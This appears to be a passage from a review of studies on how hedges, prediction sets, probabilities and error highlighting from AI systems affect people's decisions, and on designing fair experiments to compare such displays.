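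A word like "probably" can be too vague to guide a decision. If treatment is worthwhile at a probability above 60% and the doctor takes "probably" to mean anything from 50% to 70%, she can't tell from the word whether to treat.

Readers of different languages also interpreted hedges differently. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most certain ones. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases in each language, so some of these differences may come from its wording. Readers may also disagree more than the results show, because the researchers excluded people whose answers to very certain or uncertain phrases seemed implausible.

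*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people may hedge to be polite or overstate their certainty to persuade, and that readers may assume a language model has similar motives. A doctor who takes a model's "this might be ringworm" as politeness would overestimate the model's confidence.

### Hedges with and without information

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half the answers had a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...". These people agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

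The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong, and an ideal decision-maker would have ignored them. Participants probably benefited because the hedges made them more cautious about a system that was wrong half the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same caution could make people less accurate.

Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when hedges do identify errors. They showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task, in which a person gives instructions and an AI system places the pieces. Participants took the instructor's point of view and decided whether to accept each placement. 36% of the placements were correct. The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates and counts accepting a correct placement or rejecting a wrong one as a sound decision.

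| What people saw | How confident the AI sounded (0 to 100) | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Sound decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| Message and precise description of the piece | 86 | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, with hedges on known errors | 59 | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 57 | 60% | 50% | 54 |
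| Original message and a view of the board | 83 | 65% | 30% | 68 |

Adding hedges to the descriptions reduced the acceptance of wrong placements by 20.7 percentage points. It also lowered how confident the AI sounded by 27.3 points, which is not a measure of people's confidence in their own decisions. The researchers used the correct answers to choose which placements to hedge. They hedged about half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones, which no real system could do.

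Hedges based on the model's own stated uncertainty made the AI sound just as unsure but did not clearly improve decisions compared with descriptions alone. Of the 42 placements that got such a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly more than the 64% error rate for all placements. People accepted 49% of the correct placements with these hedges, compared with 87% when they saw only the descriptions. The precise description was therefore the more useful addition for a real system, because it let people check the choice themselves.

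### Uncertainty for answers, steps and words

Developers also have to choose which parts of an answer to mark as uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three options on 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. The model got four of the eight questions wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. A third saw individual words shaded by their token probabilities, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

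| Measure | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Claims and their relations | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%* |
| Final answer correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no uncertainty information. Shading words made people agree with the AI about 6 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because half of its answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. With a more accurate model, the same increase in agreement could have raised accuracy.

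The diagram reduced checking. Web searches fell from 34% to 25%, and the reported rate of clicking on links fell from 56% to 32%. The 32% figure is doubtful, because the paper later gives the diagram group's click rates as 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which can't average 32%. Participants also reported relying on the AI more, although they did not agree with it more often. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

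The displays varied in more than their level of detail, so these differences can't be attributed to detail alone. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's stated confidence. Each display also looked different, and the diagram presented arguments in a way the others didn't.

### Checking the evidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage and two documents that participants could open. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. The experiment is also a chapter of Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

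People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They used 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. The type of explanation did not clearly affect any of these rates. Each combination of certainty and correctness had only two claims, so the apparent effect of certainty may partly reflect which claims the researchers chose. Declining a verdict meant asking for more research, and people faced no penalty for asking unnecessarily.

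The percentages were easy to misread because the researchers derived certainty from entropy, rather than reporting the probability that a verdict was correct. One verdict was "False" with 31% certainty. A reader who took 31% as the probability that the claim was false would conclude that "True" was the better verdict. If certainty was 1 minus entropy in bits, for example, 31% would correspond to a probability of about 81% that the claim was false.

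Participants relied on the documents more than on the percentages. They listed the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions and the AI's certainty for 31%. Among participants who saw no written explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that saw one. As with the diagram in the medical experiment, people checked less when the screen showed more information, but they did not clearly accept more wrong answers.

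### Hiding errors or highlighting them

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) ran the closest test of how people respond to filtered claims. They showed 148 employees of their company AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. Some participants saw the wrong facts highlighted. For others, the researchers either removed the wrong facts and marked each gap or replaced them with vaguer statements. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could consult the Wikipedia page.

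| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 3.22 |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Correct facts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Wrong facts made vaguer | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing wrong facts or making them vaguer led to significantly better judgements than highlighting them, but not to significantly better judgements than the original text. Both edits increased trust, and participants did not rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete.

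The researchers used human labels to identify the wrong facts, so their filter made no mistakes of its own. A conformal filter would leave in some false claims and remove some true ones. The higher trust could then do harm, because readers who see that the software has removed doubtful claims may be less careful about the rest.

### Measures that carry over from classification

If people clearly accept or reject each answer, researchers can measure how often they accept right and wrong answers from a language model, just as they can with a classifier. Researchers need both rates because a model that hedges every answer could reduce how often people accept wrong answers simply by making them reject more answers, including right ones.

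Checking also carries over, but its value depends on how much time it takes and how many errors it corrects. In the medical experiment, participants checked less when they had the diagram, and their accuracy did not clearly change. The time saved was a benefit if accuracy stayed the same, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points, which could matter more to a doctor than a few minutes.

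Calibration and the Brier score can be applied to a language model's replies once someone defines what counts as correct. In the reply about ringworm, three of the four claims are right. A strict grader would mark the whole reply wrong and think a stated confidence of 75% too high, while a lenient grader would mark it right and think 75% too low. Scoring each claim separately avoids this but counts a mistake about a trivial detail the same as a dangerous one.

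Coverage of a label set does not carry over to free text, which has no complete list of labels. The guarantee for filtered claims applies only to the text that remains, so it can hold even if the filter removes a warning the patient needed. Chen and colleagues also measure how often a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. This is closer to what a doctor needs, but how much information is enough depends on the question. "Ringworm is a fungal infection" is enough to choose between an antifungal cream and an antibiotic, but not to decide whether a child with ringworm should stop sharing towels.

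## How can an experiment compare the methods fairly?

A clinic can't rank displays by how much each one helped people in a published experiment. Showing a model's top label raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' photograph experiment, but showing predictions lowered it by 2.4 points in Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment. People in the photograph experiment chose from 1,000 labels, and the model was right much more often than they were without help. The wildlife experiment had only two possible answers, and the researchers had chosen images that the model got right half the time. Other experiments measured confidence, trust or reliance, and nobody knows how to calculate from these how much decisions improved.

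### Comparisons that change several things at once

Testing two displays in the same experiment removes many of these differences, but the displays often differ in more than one way. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, the conformal sets had similar coverage to the fixed lists of three labels but were shorter on average. The sets could have helped because they were shorter or because their length showed how uncertain the prediction was, and the main trial's results don't establish which.

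A third group could help separate the two explanations. In the emotion task, where the sets averaged 2.49 labels, this group would see the model's top two labels for a random 51% of comments and its top three for the rest. These lists would have the same average length as the sets, but their length would carry no information, and they would probably have lower coverage. With a single model, researchers can usually match either the coverage of conformal sets or their average length, but not both, so they need a comparison group for each.

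A prediction set offers alternative answers and signals uncertainty, whereas a single label without a score does neither. A fixed list of three labels offers alternatives but doesn't show which cases are hard. To test the uncertainty signal without the alternatives, researchers could show only the top label and the number of labels in the conformal set.

Showing scores with only some of the methods can also confound a comparison. Zhang and colleagues showed softmax scores with the top label and the top ten, but not with the conformal sets. They suggest that the scores may explain why people did better with the top ten than with the sets on easy corrupted photographs, even where the sets averaged only five labels. A group that saw the sets with scores would have tested this.

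The choice of cases can decide which display performs best. Babbar and colleagues picked some images because the model's top label was wrong, which favours sets over single labels. Zhang and colleagues chose equal numbers of easy and hard photographs. Among the corrupted photographs, sets beat the top label by about 19 points on hard ones and lost by about 10 on easy ones. At those margins, the top label would have won overall if more than about two-thirds of the corrupted photographs had been easy.

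Hand-picking also undermines the coverage guarantee. Zhang and colleagues discarded photographs with obviously wrong labels or no clear subject, but they had calibrated the sets on a random sample that included such photographs. The guarantee therefore did not strictly apply even to the uncorrupted photographs people saw.

### Changing one thing at a time

A fair experiment would use one base model and show every group the same cases, drawn at random from the population used for calibration. Researchers who want more hard cases can add some, then reweight the results to match the mix of cases in that population. The comparisons below separate the effects of the estimator, the form and the guarantee.

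| Comparison | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One network's probabilities and an ensemble's | Form of the display | Estimator |
| Probabilities for every label and a conformal set computed from them | Estimator | Form |
| A conformal set and a set of labels whose probabilities add up to the same target | Estimator and form | Having the guarantee |
| The same conformal set with and without its coverage level | Estimator and labels shown | Knowing about the guarantee |

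If the model is well calibrated, the two sets in the third row will often contain the same labels, so people can hardly respond to them differently. The researchers would therefore need to repeat this comparison with a miscalibrated model, where the guarantee makes a difference. Even then, the test would cover only cases like those used for calibration.

The experiment also needs a group without help, so that researchers can tell whether any of the displays helped. They also need to measure the model's accuracy on its own. Otherwise they could recommend a display that leaves people less accurate than the model, as the conformal sets did in two of Cresswell and colleagues' three tasks.

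Participants should know roughly what the eventual users know. In Amin and colleagues' theoretical model, the benefit of an AI's output is the value of the new information it gives a person, minus a loss from using it badly. People who double-count evidence they share with the AI incur this loss. Even a weak AI helps them if little of its information overlaps with theirs, but it makes their decisions worse if the overlap is moderate. A display could therefore improve the decisions of members of the public but worsen those of doctors who have already seen the test results the AI used.

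Detecting small differences between displays requires many participants. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 9 percentage points. With 50 people per group, as in that trial, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a 2-point difference, it needs about 300 people per group. Zhang and colleagues recruited 150 per group, aiming for 95% intervals less than 10 points wide. A group of that size is large enough to show that displays are better than no help, but too small to establish a 3-point difference between sets and the top label. The experiment also needs many different cases, since a result from ten photographs may not hold for another ten.

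### A problem that participants can solve

Researchers can conclude that people decided badly only if those people had enough information to decide well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, applied this standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the tasks had right answers and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants in at least one group enough information to work out the best decision.

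They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see a model's prediction of whether a flight will be late, along with its "confidence", but aren't told how often flights are late or whether the confidence figure applies to this particular prediction, so they can't calculate the chance of a delay. The researchers therefore have no basis for saying that someone who followed a wrong prediction relied on the model too much.

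Participants also need to know how the researchers will score them, and their pay should follow the same rule. Only 7 of the 39 studies scored and paid participants by the same rule. Suppose researchers pay people for each correct diagnosis but evaluate them with the utilities for the cream and the referral. Participants who name the most likely condition are doing what they are paid to do, but the analysis will count many of their choices as mistakes.

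Even a matching rule may give people little reason to look at the display. In Wu and colleagues' example of salting a car park, suppose participants earn $1 per decision and gain or lose one cent per point. An ideal participant who ignores the forecast's uncertainty would earn $0.920 per decision on average, and one who uses it would earn $0.943, only 2.5% more. If all displays then performed alike, the reason might be that participants hadn't studied them. Researchers can do this calculation before recruiting anyone and change the task or the payments if the difference is too small.

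Finally, researchers can ask participants for their beliefs, stated as probabilities, as well as their decisions. Paying participants according to a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards honest answers. Researchers can then calculate which action each belief would justify under other utilities, without running the experiment again.

### Scoring people against the best possible result

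Suppose an ideal decision-maker with no signal gets an average utility of 0.60. She could reach 0.70 with prediction sets and 0.80 with probabilities. Real participants reach 0.68 with the sets and 0.70 with the probabilities.

| | Sets | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible utility | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| People's utility | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Share of that display's possible gain | 80% | 50% |
| Share of the best display's possible gain | 40% | 50% |

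People use the sets more efficiently, gaining 0.08 in utility out of a possible 0.10. With the probabilities they gain only 0.10 out of a possible 0.20, but their decisions are still slightly better. A clinic choosing between the displays in their current form should compare the utility people achieve with each, so it should prefer the probabilities if the difference of 0.02 is larger than chance would explain.

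For comparisons like this, Wu and colleagues measure every display against the benchmark of the most informative one, as in the last row. The sets lose 50% of the possible gain because they leave out information and another 10% because of how people use them. The probabilities lose none of it to missing information but 50% to how people use them. Better training could therefore raise utility by at most 0.02 with the sets and 0.10 with the probabilities. This breakdown would be more useful than the current ranking to a developer deciding what to improve.

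Wu and colleagues divide the loss from people's behaviour into two parts. They calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she saw only the participants' answers and knew what usually happens after each one. Suppose she could reach 0.77 using the answers people gave when shown probabilities. The gap between 0.80 and 0.77, or 15% of the possible gain, is "belief loss", which arises when people give the same answer in cases that the display distinguishes. The gap between 0.77 and 0.70, another 35%, is "optimisation loss", which arises when people answer these cases differently but choose the wrong actions.

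A doctor who understands that a patient has a 30% chance of condition B but still prescribes the cream has an optimisation problem. She needs to learn to refer patients when that chance is above 18%, and a clearer display may not help. If the experiment records only "cream" or "refer", it can't show that she distinguished a 30% chance from a 5% one, and the method would attribute much of her loss to her beliefs about the patient's condition. This is another reason to ask participants for probabilities.

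Comparing participants' scores with the baseline of 0.60 doesn't show how much the display helped them. They may learn something from the display and still score below the baseline, or score above it without any display because they can recognise some conditions themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) deals with this problem for displays that explain an AI's output. It first calculates how much an ideal user could gain, then how much of that gain is missing from people's unaided decisions, and finally how much the display changes their decisions. The same three steps would work for sets and probabilities. If people's unaided decisions already capture nearly all of the gain, no way of showing the information will help them much.

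### Following the model in the wrong cases

Researchers often attribute disappointing results to people trusting the model too much or too little. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "reliance loss", which comes from following the model too often or too rarely, from "discrimination loss", which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To measure both, researchers need each person's own answer, the model's answer and the person's final choice.

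Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. Fifty of the cases have sharp photographs, and the model is right in 80% of those. The other 50 have blurred photographs, and the model is right in 30% of those. The doctor follows the model in 60 cases, 36 with sharp photographs and 24 with blurred ones.

| Way of choosing | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always her own answer | 45 |
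| Always the model's answer | 55 |
| What she did | 57 |
| Best way to follow the model in exactly 60 cases | 71 |
| Best way to choose, following the model in the 50 sharp cases | 75 |

She could get at most 20 more answers right than by always following the model. She loses 4 of these (20%) by following it in 60 cases instead of 50, and another 14 (70%) by choosing the wrong 60 cases in which to follow it. By this definition she over-relies on the model, but telling her to trust it less could lower her score. If she followed it in 50 cases with the same mix of sharp and blurred photographs, she would get only 55 right. She needs help recognising when the model is likely to fail.

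Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with questions from a US law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker, choosing between the AI's answer and the person's, would barely have beaten always following the AI. That experiment could hardly have shown people with the AI outperforming the AI alone, whichever display it used.

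The benchmark can be too high when every case is unique, because calculating it from the recorded outcomes then assumes that the ideal chooser knows every answer in advance. This can exaggerate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this benchmark in their main figures, but they reached the same conclusions after grouping similar cases.

Their method suits a model that gives one answer. A set such as {A, B} doesn't favor one label over the other, so "following the model" has no clear meaning when the doctor's own answer is already in the set. Wu and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it needs only the display, the decision and the outcome.

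### What a utility score leaves out

All this scoring depends on a stated utility, which real doctors may not know or agree on. If researchers ask people for their beliefs, they can rescore the same answers under many utilities and report where the ranking of displays changes. But this assumes people would act on the beliefs they report. In a third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and their yes-or-no decisions did not follow any fixed threshold in the probabilities they stated. A fair experiment should therefore record both beliefs and decisions.

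Some critics also worry that a single clear target suppresses the variety of values people bring to a decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline reply that when a task is unclear, differences between participants may reflect only different guesses about what the researchers want. They suggest first studying what people in a given job value, then giving those values to participants in a later experiment. This is sensible, but a result based on one hospital's values may not hold at a hospital with different values.

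Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that expected utility applies only when people already know the options, the goals and the possible outcomes. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker might have done better to wait or turn back, which a score for choosing the shorter path would not reflect. Benk and Sokol would instead judge whether people framed the decision well and used a suitable strategy, but they concede that few would call the hiker's choice a success after the injury, however sound the reasoning.

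The objection limits what an experiment can show, but the comparison can still be useful. Choosing between a cream and a referral is close enough to a settled problem for a score to be informative. A score would not be informative for an open-ended consultation, and Benk and Sokol don't offer a measure that could rank two displays in that setting.

A score misses some other benefits only because the task ends too soon. Hullman and colleagues point out that uncertainty may prompt a doctor to gather more evidence, and they suggest a two-stage task in which she can accept a lower score to investigate before deciding. In the earlier example with three types of telehealth patient, suppose a test reveals the true condition but lowers her score by 0.20. If she has to diagnose at once, the model's top label is worth 0.083 to an ideal user and the prediction set is worth nothing. If she can order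 the test first, the ranking reverses. The set is worth 0.033 because it identifies the patients who don't need testing, and the top label is worth nothing because testing everyone is at least as good as relying on it.

Experiments can also use longer tasks. In their wildfire experiment, Straitouri and colleagues scored the total reward from each game instead of individual moves, which captures how an early choice affects later ones. But a total doesn't show which moves the support improved, and the best possible total may be unknown in a complex game. The AI agent's total could not serve as the benchmark, because people with its support did better than the agent did. Longer tasks also don't solve the problem of unknown utilities, since the researchers still chose the rewards.

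To measure what people learn from a method, an experiment must test them later without it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices judged whether blood cells were cancerous, first with feedback, then with an AI's help, and finally alone. The AI gave its original probabilities (often too cautious), recalibrated probabilities, or yes-or-no predictions. The main finding was that miscalibrated AI improved people's own calibration. An experiment that scored only the decisions people made with the AI would have missed this benefit.

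It is harder to measure whether people think more widely. Zhang and colleagues counted the steps between a person's answer and the right one in a hierarchy of labels. On the hard corrupted photographs, this distance averaged 3.4 steps where the sets were longer and 4.2 where they were shorter, though accuracy differed less clearly. The longer sets may have pointed people towards the right kind of object, but the photographs also differed. A wrong answer that is close to the right one is valuable only if it leads to a better action. For example, confusing melanoma with a harmless mole is a serious error even if the two look similar.

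A display can also encourage doctors to vary their advice when nobody knows which treatment is better. Adding up expected utilities does not reward this variety, because giving everyone the treatment with the higher expected utility always scores at least as well. Researchers who value variety would have to score the worst result across several plausible populations, or count what the clinic learns from trying both treatments.

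Accountability may need a separate measure. A list of the conditions the program suggested could help a hospital investigate a missed diagnosis, even if the list didn't change the doctor's decision. The hospital could test this by asking reviewers to reconstruct past decisions from different kinds of records, but it would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better explanation afterwards.
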